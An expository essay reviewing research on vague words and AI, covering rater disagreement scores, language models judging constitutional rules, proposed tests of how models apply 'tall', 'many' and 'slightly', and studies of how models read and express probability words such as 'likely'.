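Suppose every member of an undecided panel of ten raters has a judgement of 0.5. In a divided panel of ten, five have a judgement of 0 and five have a judgement of 1. Both panels average 0.5, so both score 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible score.

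| Panel | Within raters | Between raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: all at 0.5 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Divided: half at 0, half at 1 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 1 |

Suppose both panels are asked whether the 180 cm man is tall. The divided panel might consist of five people who set the threshold at 178 cm and five who set it at 182 cm. Each would be using "tall" precisely and could tell us their threshold, whereas members of the undecided panel could not. Indecision within raters is therefore closer to what philosophers mean by vagueness, though real speakers may both hesitate and disagree.

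But a judgement of 0.5 does not always mean indecision. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that students may not use AI for homework and a student who uses it to quiz herself. A rater may be quite sure that the rule does not cover this case, and so neither permits nor prohibits it. The judgement is still 0.5, so it counts as indecision. Someone who is sure that a case is borderline also would not necessarily say "permitted" half the time.

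The score also depends on the cases and the raters, so it can only compare rules tested in the same way in the same study. Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 university speech policies and 20 cases based on real controversies. Thirty people rated each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. The researchers also had a language model play a range of raters, and the resulting scores ranked the policies in a moderately similar order to the human scores, with a correlation of 0.48. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker match. Simulated raters can therefore help to compare drafts of a rule, but they can't replace human raters.

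### When AI systems apply vague rules

Some developers train language models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge responses. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

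He and colleagues measure disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts, which they describe as an approximation of "aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity". Unlike DELTA, this entropy does not separate indecision from difference.

They also reworded five rules to reduce disagreement. To do this, they gave one model twelve different instructions for interpreting rules, based on lawyers' methods. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment. After they changed this wording to "not promote or condone", the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

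Nearly all the disagreement about this rule disappeared under the new version, which still contains the vague words "cruelty" and "degrading" and makes neither more precise. Most of the disagreement therefore probably did not come from the vagueness of those words. More likely, it arose because most of the conversations had nothing to do with cruelty. A soup recipe clearly does not promote torture, but it is hard to say whether it discourages torture.

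Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found another source of disagreement, which is the method used to apply a list of principles. They used language models to summarise people's choices between pairs of responses as a list of principles, and then tried to predict further choices from the list. One method gave the whole list to a language model. Another applied each principle separately and took a majority vote. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time.

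This figure measures doubt about how to combine principles, which can arise even if each principle is precise. "Prefer the response with fewer words" and "prefer the response with more citations" are both easy to apply, but when they conflict, we can't tell from the principles alone which response to prefer.

Clifford and colleagues' comparison of single principles is more relevant to vague words. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed about which response it favoured 72% of the time. When the same model judged twice, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Using the same model for both judgements therefore reduces conflict by less than a third, from about 28% to 19.5%. Clifford and colleagues emphasise the real differences between models, but a model's inconsistency with itself is at least as important here.

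That inconsistency may be partly random noise, since a language model usually picks each word with some randomness. A developer can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable word, which would make the verdicts more consistent but leave the principle just as vague.

The split in the DELTA score matters to a developer who checks a rule by running one model many times. If the models resemble the undecided panel, the verdicts will vary from run to run and the developer will notice. If they resemble the divided panel, every run will give the same verdict, and the problem will appear only when the developer switches to another model. A developer with a divided panel can fix the rule by stating which of the competing readings they intend, while one with an undecided panel may first have to decide where to draw the line.

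A score of 0 would not show that a rule is precise. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that models may force borderline cases into definite categories, hiding from users that they were borderline. If every model on a panel called men tall if they were at least 180 cm and not tall otherwise, both parts of the score would be 0 for every height, even though English speakers still hesitate over borderline heights.

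### Whether "aleatoric" is the right word

Unlike a coin toss, the question of whether the man of 180 cm is tall has no outcome that would settle a bet. We can create an outcome by choosing an English speaker at random and asking whether he is tall. If 40% of speakers would say "tall", the probability of that answer is 0.4, and "aleatoric" describes the uncertainty about the answer well.

But that is uncertainty about which speaker we will choose and what they will say. If speakers resemble the divided panel, we can remove the uncertainty by finding out who the speaker is. If they resemble the undecided panel, this will not help, and the speaker will hesitate until they decide how to use the word. "Aleatoric" is therefore a reasonable name for the variation in people's verdicts, but not for the vagueness that may cause it.

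Vagueness is not "epistemic" in the machine-learning sense either, because more data would not reveal where a vague word's boundary lies, even if epistemicists are right that it has one.

How vagueness is labelled can affect what a system does. Nahum and colleagues recommend asking for clarification or declining to answer when a question is ambiguous, and hedging or looking things up when the model lacks knowledge. If a system already has the height of the 180 cm man and the comparison class, it would do better to say that he is a borderline case. If the user needs a yes or no, the system can ask them to choose a cutoff that suits their purpose.

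## How to measure the way a model applies vague words, and what tests have found

To test how a language model applies "tall", we first need to know how people apply it when they know a man's exact height. Psychologists and linguists have measured this by telling people a man's height and asking whether he is tall.

### How people apply "tall" to a known height

In *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives*, Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2024) asked 98 native English speakers about four pairs of adjectives: short and tall, young and old, slow and fast, and cold and warm. Each question stated a value and specified the comparison class, such as adult men or summer days in London. In one task, people moved a slider between "short" and "tall" to show how inclined they were to use each word. In another, they judged statements such as "A person whose age is 66 years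 is old" true or false. Each person judged 30 values per pair in each task. The heights centred on 5.9 feet (about 180 cm).

Researchers usually summarise such answers with an S-shaped curve:

f(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (h − m)))

Here h is a man's height in centimetres and f(h) is how readily people call him tall, on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve crosses 0.5 at the midpoint m, and k sets how steeply it rises. With m = 181 cm and k = 0.4, the curve gives 0.03 at 172 cm, 0.40 at 180 cm, 0.60 at 182 cm and 0.97 at 190 cm.

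People do not agree on where a vague word starts to apply or where it fully applies. Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, recruited 295 people and gave each person one of 12 adjectives and eight items with stated measurements. For relative adjectives such as "tall", the scale had no point beyond which everyone agreed that the word applied. Ratings for absolute adjectives such as "full" did not jump at the theoretical boundary either, which fits the loose way people use those words.

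Verheyen, Dewil and Égré (2018), in *Subjectivity in gradable adjectives*, found that people disagree about who is "tall" partly because they compare others with themselves, so taller people tend to require a greater height before they call someone tall.

A single person's threshold may also vary. In *Vagueness and pragmatic reasoning in quantified sentences*, Cremers models this by giving each person a bell curve of possible thresholds instead of one fixed threshold. The curve's average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) differ from person to person.

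The two kinds of variation add up. If they are independent, and everyone wavers by the same amount:

population spread = √(spread within a person² + spread between people's averages²)

Suppose each person's threshold for calling a man tall varies with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and people's average thresholds vary around 181 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The population's spread is then √(9 + 16) = 5 cm. A person whose average is 181 cm would call a man of 184 cm tall 84% of the time, but only 73% of verdicts across the population would be "tall". The population's curve is therefore flatter than a typical person's.

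Researchers can also mistake sincere disagreement for inattention at the ends of the scale, where they expect everyone to agree. Cremers first planned to reject anyone who put the slider on the wrong side for the lowest or highest value, which would have removed 89 of 417 people. Many of those 89 seemed to be answering sincerely, especially about "hot", possibly because the experiment took place in winter. Cremers relaxed the rule for relative adjectives and excluded 51 people for inattention instead.

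Cremers and Kalvelyte also asked about sentences such as "Students A and B are tall". Of three rules for predicting these ratings, the best was to take the lower of a person's ratings for the two students. This is the minimum rule that Schiffer and many degree theorists use. The result is also consistent with the laws of probability, which give the lower figure here because, as with Tim and Tek, anyone who counts the shorter student as tall must count the taller one as tall too. Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that, for the sentences they tested, the minimum rule is equivalent to a probabilistic version of Williamson's epistemicism.

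### Thresholds and typical examples

Two theories explain why the curve rises gradually. In the threshold model, people compare a man's height with a varying minimum for "tall". In the prototype model, they compare him with a typical tall man and a typical short man, and choose the word for whichever is closer in height.

Johnson and colleagues tested both by asking people for their thresholds and typical values. In their example of the prototype model, someone gives 8, 10 and 12°C as typical of a cold summer's day in London and 20, 22 and 24°C as typical of a warm one. Pairing each cold value with each warm one gives nine pairs. A day of 15.5°C is closer to the warm value in three of the pairs, so it counts as warm to degree 0.33. A day of 16.5°C is closer to the warm value in six, so its degree is 0.67.

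Both models predicted people's judgements well. The threshold model did slightly better, but the difference was close to zero for most people. Johnson and colleagues relied on descriptive statistics and visual inspection rather than a formal comparison.

Similar results are to be expected, because on a single scale the prototype model is equivalent to a threshold model. For example, a temperature is closer to 20°C than to 8°C exactly when it is above 14°C, the midpoint. The two theories differ more clearly for colours, which vary in several respects at once. *Measuring Graded Membership* (2016) located the typical blues and greens in a space of colours and used them to predict how blue or green people would find the shades in between. The predictions matched people's judgements well enough to support the prototype model.

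Verheyen and Égré (2018) found in *Typicality and graded membership* that, for adjectives, the prototype model's predictions improved when some examples could be more typical than others. We can still test a language model on "tall" without choosing between the theories, because we can compare its curve with people's without knowing what produces either one.

### How the curve moves with the comparison class

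*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually detailed data on how context shifts a curve, using 16,800 ratings of how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "a long time ago" described six events at various stated times. In one question, Tom's birthday was one day ago and the statement to rate was "Tom had his birthday recently."

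In their model, each adverbial keeps the same meaning, and the event stretches or compresses the time scale. With the values they fitted, "recently" drops to 0.5 about two hours after someone brushes their teeth, but about seven and a half months after a wedding. A single threshold for "recently" would be badly wrong for at least one of these events. Their model fitted the ratings about as well as one with a separate curve for every combination of word and event, with fewer parameters.

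### A direct test for a language model

We could adapt these experiments into a test that takes the same form for language models and people. A question might read: "A man's height is 180 cm. Is he tall for an adult man in the United States? Answer yes or no." Every question states the height and the comparison class, and only the height changes, for example from 150 cm to 210 cm in steps of 2 cm. Each question starts a new conversation, so the model's earlier answers cannot affect its later ones.

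We then repeat the series for other comparison classes, such as jockeys and professional basketball players. A model that lacks information about jockeys' heights might fail here even if it applies "tall" correctly, so the question should also state the average height of the class and how much heights vary within it.

We can compare the model's curve with people's in four respects:

| Feature | What to calculate | A failure would mean that the model |
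|---|---|---|
| Position | The height at which the curve crosses 0.5 | Is stricter or more generous than speakers |
| Steepness | The value of k | Switches too abruptly or too gradually |
| Order | How often a taller man gets a lower value | Contradicts itself |
| Response to the class | How far the crossing point moves | Uses much the same standard for everyone |

The step model from the calibration example, whose output jumped from 0 to 1 between 179 cm and 182 cm, would pass on position and order but fail on steepness. The constant model's output never crosses 0.5, so it has no position to compare.

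The test also needs a control, because a gradual curve might come from errors in comparing numbers rather than from the vagueness of "tall". If we ask whether each man is "taller than 180 cm", the curve should be a sharp step. If that curve is also gradual, the model has trouble comparing numbers, and its curve for "tall" is hard to interpret.

### Yes-or-no probabilities, samples and ratings

Researchers can get a curve from a language model in several ways, which may give different results. The most direct is to read the probability the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" as its next word.

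Another way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model says "yes". If the model answers immediately, the share of "yes" answers approaches the probability of "yes", but only at a temperature of 1, the standard setting for randomness. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the steepness of the curve, so a probability of 0.60 for the 182 cm man becomes 0.69. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the likelier word, so the curve becomes a step even if the underlying probabilities change gradually.

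If the model reasons before it answers, the two methods can differ even at the standard temperature. The reasoning in each run may nearly settle the answer, so the final probability of "yes" is close to 0 or 1. But if 40% of runs end in "yes", the share is 0.4.

We can also ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how well "tall" describes each man, but this differs from asking whether he is tall. A speaker can rate "tall" at 40 for the man of 180 cm and still answer "no" every time when asked if he is tall. The speaker's ratings then rise gradually with height, while the yes-or-no answers switch at a single height, and neither pattern is a mistake. We should therefore compare a model's ratings with people's ratings, and its yes-or-no answers with people's yes-or-no answers.

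### Why matching the population is not enough

We can compare a model's curve with the share of people who call each man tall. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which tests whether models can help establish the ordinary meaning of words, makes this kind of comparison between the probability a model gives to a verdict and the share of people who reached that verdict, using 138 items and judgements from 1,346 people. That share is a sensible target if we want to know how far a community agrees.

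Matching the population would not show that the model uses "tall" in the graded way a single hesitant speaker does. If 40% of people call the 180 cm man tall, they might have different sharp thresholds, like the divided panel, or they might all waver, like the undecided one. A model that gives him 0.4 matches the population in either case.

Even when individuals waver, the population's curve is flatter than a typical person's. A model that matched the population exactly would therefore seem more indecisive than most of its users if they saw its answers one at a time.

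Individual data can help separate these cases. Johnson and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers as well as to everyone's combined. We could ask a model about a series of heights in each of many conversations. If its answers switch cleanly from "no" to "yes" in every conversation, but at a different height each time, the model behaves like several speakers, each with a sharp threshold. If its answers about middling heights are mixed within each conversation, it behaves more like one speaker who wavers. Earlier answers may influence later ones, so people would have to take the test in the same form to be compared with the model.

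### Tests of adjectives

The closest published study to this design is *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which is about the word "strong". It described a game of tug-of-war in which players' strengths average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. It then told people that "Jack is strong", or a variation on it, and asked them to set a slider to the threshold that the sentence implied. Sixty people took part, 30 in each of two experiments.

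The model was OpenAI's Codex, which writes computer code. Lipkin and colleagues had it translate each sentence into a line of code such as "strength > 60", and they recorded the probability it gave to each threshold from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. We can turn these probabilities into an application curve by adding up, for each strength, the probabilities of all the thresholds below it. For example, if thresholds of 50, 60 and 70 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the probability that "strong" applies to a player with a strength of 65 is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

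Codex's thresholds resembled people's for "strong" and for versions such as "very strong", but for only half of the sentences in that set that contained a negation, such as "not weak". When the sentences described how weak Jack was, Codex tended to set the threshold too high, and it matched people only on the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength".

The other experiment added leagues for beginners, intermediate players and professionals, with average strengths of 30, 50 and 70. Codex matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, including some that only hinted at the league, such as one about "someone new to the game". Half of the 18 were control sentences about "at least average" strength, which is precise once the averages are known. Codex matched people on all nine of those and on eight of the nine vague sentences.

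These results do concern graded application, and they are good evidence that the model adjusted its threshold to the comparison class. They are weaker evidence about steepness. Lipkin and colleagues set the spread of the model's probabilities for each sentence by fitting them to people's answers to the other sentences, so the width of the model's curve came partly from human data. A "match" also meant only that the two distributions were closer than chance. Each person gave one threshold per sentence, so the spread in the human data is variation between people.

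Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021), in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, tested LXMERT, an earlier kind of model that answers questions about pictures. The yes-or-no questions contained "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" or "young". People answered with a slider from "no" to "yes", and their average ratings for "cloudy" rose gradually from clear skies to overcast ones. The model's outputs were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Its vocabulary included "partly cloudy" and "overcast", but more than 98% of its probability went to "yes" and "no".

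The model was also less accurate on borderline pictures. In one set, it was right about "sunny" 99.67% of the time when all ten annotators agreed and 69.78% of the time when at least one did not. This drop alone is weak evidence that the model's curve was too steep, because the test still compared the model with a single yes-or-no label where people had disagreed. The outputs near 0 and 1 are better evidence of this.

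The human ratings also give some evidence that individuals hesitate over borderline cases. If five people had chosen 0 and five had chosen 100, the standard error (the uncertainty of the average) would have been about 17 points. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report fairly low standard errors even in the middle of the range, so many people must have put the slider somewhere in between. But the researchers excluded annotators who often disagreed with the majority, which makes people look more alike than they are.

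S-shaped curves also fitted the human ratings far better than the model's outputs, which they fitted no better than random numbers. This comparison favours people because the pictures were ordered by their average human rating, so those averages were bound to rise steadily. A fairer test would order the pictures by an independent measure, such as the percentage of the sky that clouds cover. The ratings for "young" and "old" also mix doubt about the person's age with doubt about the word, because a picture leaves the age uncertain.

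In a similar experiment without pictures, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave models a noun with a correct or incorrect definition and asked whether the statement was true. The fitting error was 0.051 for people and 0.326 for random numbers, and the models were close to the random figure or worse. But rating a definition of "T-shirt" doesn't measure how readily a person or model applies the word to a garment.

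Other studies of adjectives test related abilities. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) trained models to call shapes big or small, with the right answers set by a formula that predicts human judgements well. A model that learns the formula perfectly switches abruptly from "small" to "big" at the formula's threshold, whether or not people hesitate there. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) tests whether models place "warm" and "hot" on the same scale and treat "hot" as the stronger word. A model could do both and still be inconsistent about whether a day of 22°C is warm.

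### Tests of "many" and "few"

Quantities are easier to state exactly than cloudiness. In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how people and models apply "many", "few", "more than half" and "less than half". For example, they said that 234 out of 500 balls were yellow and asked whether many of the balls were yellow. They varied the numbers and the objects. They recruited 400 people and tested 15 models, including GPT-4o.

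For each phrase, the researchers found the proportion at which "yes" and "no" answers were equally common, and compared the models' proportion with people's. On average, the three GPT models differed from people by 15.7 percentage points for "many" and 27.7 for "few", but by 6.7 for "more than half" and 16.8 for "less than half". Nearly all groups of models matched people better on the precise phrases than on the vague ones.

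The models also tended to accept a smaller proportion as "many" when the total was larger, while people's crossing points stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been responding to the number of yellow balls as well as the proportion.

This study follows much of the design above, because it states the facts, varies the quantity and includes precise phrases as controls. But it measures only where answers change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes", not how gradually they change. A model that switched from "no" to "yes" at exactly 40% would match a population whose agreement rose slowly as the quantity increased from 20% to 60%, if half the population agreed at 40%.

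Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, used photographs of between 2 and 100 objects. They collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who used a slider to show how accurate statements such as "There are many apples in the image" were. Average ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, while those for "few" and "a few" fell. Wong and colleagues then tested five models that can process images, in three ways:

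- **Production.** They asked the model to describe the amount in the picture and measured how probable each statement was as its answer.
- **Rating.** They asked the model to rate each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100.
- **Multiple choice.** They listed the statements and measured the probability of each option's letter.

The table shows how strongly the results for "many" correlated with people's ratings in two of these tests. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

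| Model | Production | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Molmo | −0.17 | 0.28 |
| InstructBLIP | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Judged by the production test alone, Molmo uses "many" slightly backwards, but the multiple-choice test suggests that it uses the word roughly as people do. In the rating test, the models that gave usable answers mostly chose numbers near 0 or 100, and the two LLaVA models accepted "some" for almost any number of objects. Small changes to the question also affected the results. When the prompt asked the models to describe the image and did not mention the amount, the resemblance to people's ratings disappeared.

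These results concern graded application, but they do not show how closely any model's curve matches people's. If a model's values were always half of people's, the correlation would be perfect even though the curve was wrong. The models also had to estimate how many objects were in the picture, so some of their errors may be counting errors. Wong and colleagues averaged the human ratings, which they note may hide differences between people.

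### Clues on a scale, and "slightly" as a number

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which one player sees a target on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue to help another player guess it. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The study covers 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each, and 40 people guessed each target.

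The models tested included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, but people's guesses varied more than the models' did.

The game measures how well a player works out what someone meant by a clue, not how the player applies a vague word. If a model places "early winter" at 76 on the scale between hot and cold, we still don't know whether it would call early winter "cold", or how its answer would change for a slightly milder day. The result does show that large models are good at judging where things fall on many scales, which they would need to do to apply words such as "cold" well.

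Another study, *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and recorded the percentage of time the model then set. It tested ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", over 6,620 runs.

When the instruction did not include how much time the architects already spent on innovation, and the temperature was 0, the ten words produced only five median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the five stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the answers more varied but did not change this overall pattern.

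The model may still be able to tell "slightly" from "somewhat". A person who did not know the current figure could not choose a sensible value for "slightly more" either. The study also had no instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may have been the model's usual response to a request for more. Nobody gave the same instructions to people, who might also treat the four weakest words alike.

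The runs that stated the current figure are more informative. When that figure was 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced values about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. When it was 75%, the median result was 80% for all ten words. When it was 89%, the model left it unchanged in all 30 runs for each of "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", but usually raised it for "drastically", to a median of about 91%.

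Some loss of contrast is reasonable when there is little room left to increase. The study also found that the starting figure explained about ten times as much of the variation in the results as the word did. Part of this was inevitable because the study mainly measured the final percentage, not the increase. A model that always added 5 points for "slightly" would still give very different final percentages from different starting points.

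The study measures whether stronger words lead to larger numbers, but not how readily the model calls a given increase "slight". Someone who responds to "slightly" by adding 5 points might also accept 2 or 8 points as slight, and a single answer does not show that range. To find the application curve, we would ask the model whether an increase from 20% to 25% is slight, then from 20% to 26%, and so on, and ask people the same questions.

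No published study appears to have run the full test of position, steepness, order and comparison class on a current model. A small test could ask about 31 heights in three comparison classes, 50 times each. That would take 4,650 short answers, fewer than the number of runs in the study of intensity words. Johnson and colleagues have measured individual people's curves for "tall" among adult men, but the curves for jockeys and basketball players would need a new survey.

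## Words such as "likely", which are vague and also express uncertainty

"Likely" is a gradable predicate like "tall", but its scale is probability. "Rain is likely" is true if the probability of rain reaches the threshold for "likely". If a vase holds 55 red marbles and 45 black ones, the chance of drawing a red one is exactly 0.55, but it may still be unclear whether drawing red is "likely".

Some theories give such words exact thresholds. For example, "possible" might mean a probability above 0, and "unlikely" a probability below 0.5. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, tested whether exact thresholds can explain how people talk. They showed 255 people pictures of vases with 100 red and black marbles and asked them to describe the chance of drawing a red one without using numbers. The use of each expression rose and fell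 gradually as the number of red marbles changed.

Sharp thresholds can still produce this pattern. Someone who sees 95 red marbles could truthfully call red "possible", but "almost certain" is more informative. People also misjudge how many marbles there are. When van Tiel and colleagues allowed for both effects, a model with sharp thresholds predicted people's choices about as well as one in which words fit probabilities by degrees.

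The words people choose therefore do not show us an application curve. Someone who would never choose "possible" to describe 95 red marbles may still say "yes" when asked whether red is possible. *Verbal probabilities* describes a more direct measure, the membership function, which records how well each probability fits a phrase on a scale from 0 to 1.

The threshold for "likely" also depends on context. In an example from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, tested batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People pick 2.5 hours as a "likely" duration, even though far fewer than half the batteries may last exactly that long. They seem to compare each duration with the alternatives, much as they compare a man's height with other men's.

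### Two forecasters who say "very likely"

A sentence with "likely" can go wrong because the speaker's credence is inaccurate or because the word does not fit the credence. Listeners might, for example, take "very likely" to mean a probability of about 0.85, close to the 83% that *Verbal probabilities* gives for the average intelligence analyst.

Nora has a credence of 0.55 in rain on certain days, and it rains on 55% of them. Omar has a credence of 0.9 on similar days, and it also rains on 55% of them. Both tell their listeners that rain is "very likely", so both sets of listeners expect rain far too often. We can split the gap into two parts:

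heard − rain rate = (heard − credence) + (credence − rain rate)

Here "heard" is the probability that listeners take from the words. The table adds Priya, who also has a credence of 0.55 and says "very likely", but it rains on 85% of the days when she says this.

| Forecaster | Credence | Rain rate | Heard | Word error | Credence error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
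| Omar | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.05 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Priya | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |

Nora needs a different phrase, while Omar needs better forecasts. If Omar only learned to say "about even" on those days, his listeners would be well informed, but he would still make bad bets on rain. Priya's listeners get the right number because her two errors cancel out.

Omar's word error of −0.05 is hardly a mistake, since "very likely" fits 0.9 as well as 0.85. There is no exact credence at which Nora's phrase would become correct. Few people would accept "very likely" at 0.55, but people might well disagree about it at 0.75.

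### How models read probability words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probabilities 11 expressions convey, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One prompt asked for only a number from 0 to 100, and another also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered each prompt ten times per expression. The researchers compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz (1990) drew from 20 studies of people.

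On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and nearly always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. That human average is a poor summary, because people's answers cluster near 0 and near 50.

Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely". So if a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may assume a lower probability than the model would give the word. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

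Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models could turn a number into a word and then recover the number from the word. They gave a model a probability, such as 72, and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked what number the phrase represented. If the model said "likely" and then 75, the error was 3. They did this 150 times per model.

| Model | Average error | Different numbers given | Lowest possible error |
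|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.49 | 15 | 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.63 | 15 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 7.05 | 14 | 1.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.02 | 14 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.77 | 10 | 2.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.71 | 12 | 2.08 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model that uses only a few phrases has to round. With k different numbers, the average error cannot be lower than 25/k. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, and four of the 19 models had a higher average error than that.

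A low error shows only that a model is self-consistent. A model that described a 20% chance as "likely" and then translated "likely" back to 20% would have no error, but it would mislead its users.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) put 14 expressions of uncertainty in sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". They asked 94 people and ten models how probable the speaker thought the event was. Their main score was the chance that an answer matched that of a randomly chosen person. Individual people averaged 17.6%. Seven of the ten models did better, and Gemini scored highest, at 25.4%.

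This score has the same weakness as scoring "tall" against the majority verdict. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 27.6%, the highest possible, while one whose answers varied exactly as people's do would score only about 17.6%. The models' answers varied less than people's, which raised their scores.

Belem and colleagues also found that a model's own beliefs affect how it interprets other people's words. The models were supposed to report the speaker's credence, so the truth of the statement should not have mattered. But six of the best models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower for clearly false statements than for common knowledge, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru. The difference was much smaller for people.

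### Linguistic calibration

Linguistic calibration is the match between the confidence that a model's wording conveys and how often the model is right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied it in nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the models used expressions of certainty, such as "I'm confident", 47% of their answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, people relied on answers with such expressions nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements, which contain no expression of confidence, about as often. Plain statements therefore convey high confidence too.

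The 47% shows that users should not trust the models' expressions of certainty, but it does not show why. The models may have been too sure of their answers, like Omar, or they may have chosen words that were too strong, like Nora. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of research on how models express uncertainty, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty about whether an answer is right from uncertainty about how to put that uncertainty into words. They know of no earlier work that draws this distinction for language models.

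To calculate a calibration error, researchers have to convert each phrase into a number, and the result depends on the numbers they choose. Nora's error is 0.30 if "very likely" counts as 0.85, but 0 if it counts as 0.55. If researchers choose the number separately for each forecaster to match the outcomes, all three have an error of 0, because "very likely" then means the share of days on which it rained.

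In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose the numbers in a similar way. They had models answer questions using words for uncertainty, then found, for each word, the number that best predicted whether the answers were correct. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions, alongside averages from studies of people.

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's average |
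|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and people attach different levels of confidence to these words. But the fitted numbers reflect how often GPT-4o was right, not how confident it was. It may have been fairly confident when it used "likely", but wrong. This explanation is at least as plausible as their conclusion, because Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4o interprets such words much as people do. The fit can still help predict errors, but it cannot show how much confidence GPT-4o expresses with "likely".

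In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) instead fix the meaning of each phrase before calculating the error. They represent each phrase as a probability distribution, because people use "likely" for a range of probabilities and disagree about where that range lies. For radiologists, they took the distributions from a survey of how radiologists understand such phrases. For language models, they compared phrases and distributions suggested by GPT-4o with ones from a survey of the public, and GPT-4o's gave better calibration. This does not show that ordinary users would be better informed, because they do not know which distribution GPT-4o suggested for each phrase.

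Even a mapping based on how listeners interpret the words gives only the total error, which is the same for Nora and Omar. To isolate the credence error, we need a mapping based on how the speaker uses the words. If we know that Nora says "very likely" when her credence is 0.55, we can convert her words back into credences and find that they are well calibrated.

### How to separate the two errors

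Some researchers compare a model's wording with its confidence, regardless of accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use "faithful uncertainty" to describe wording that matches confidence. On their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. By this standard, Omar's wording is faithful even though his forecasts are bad, while Nora's wording is not faithful.

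Such a comparison still needs numbers for the words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes them from a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 common expressions. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses another language model to score the wording, with examples based on studies of people. For short answers, its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.884.

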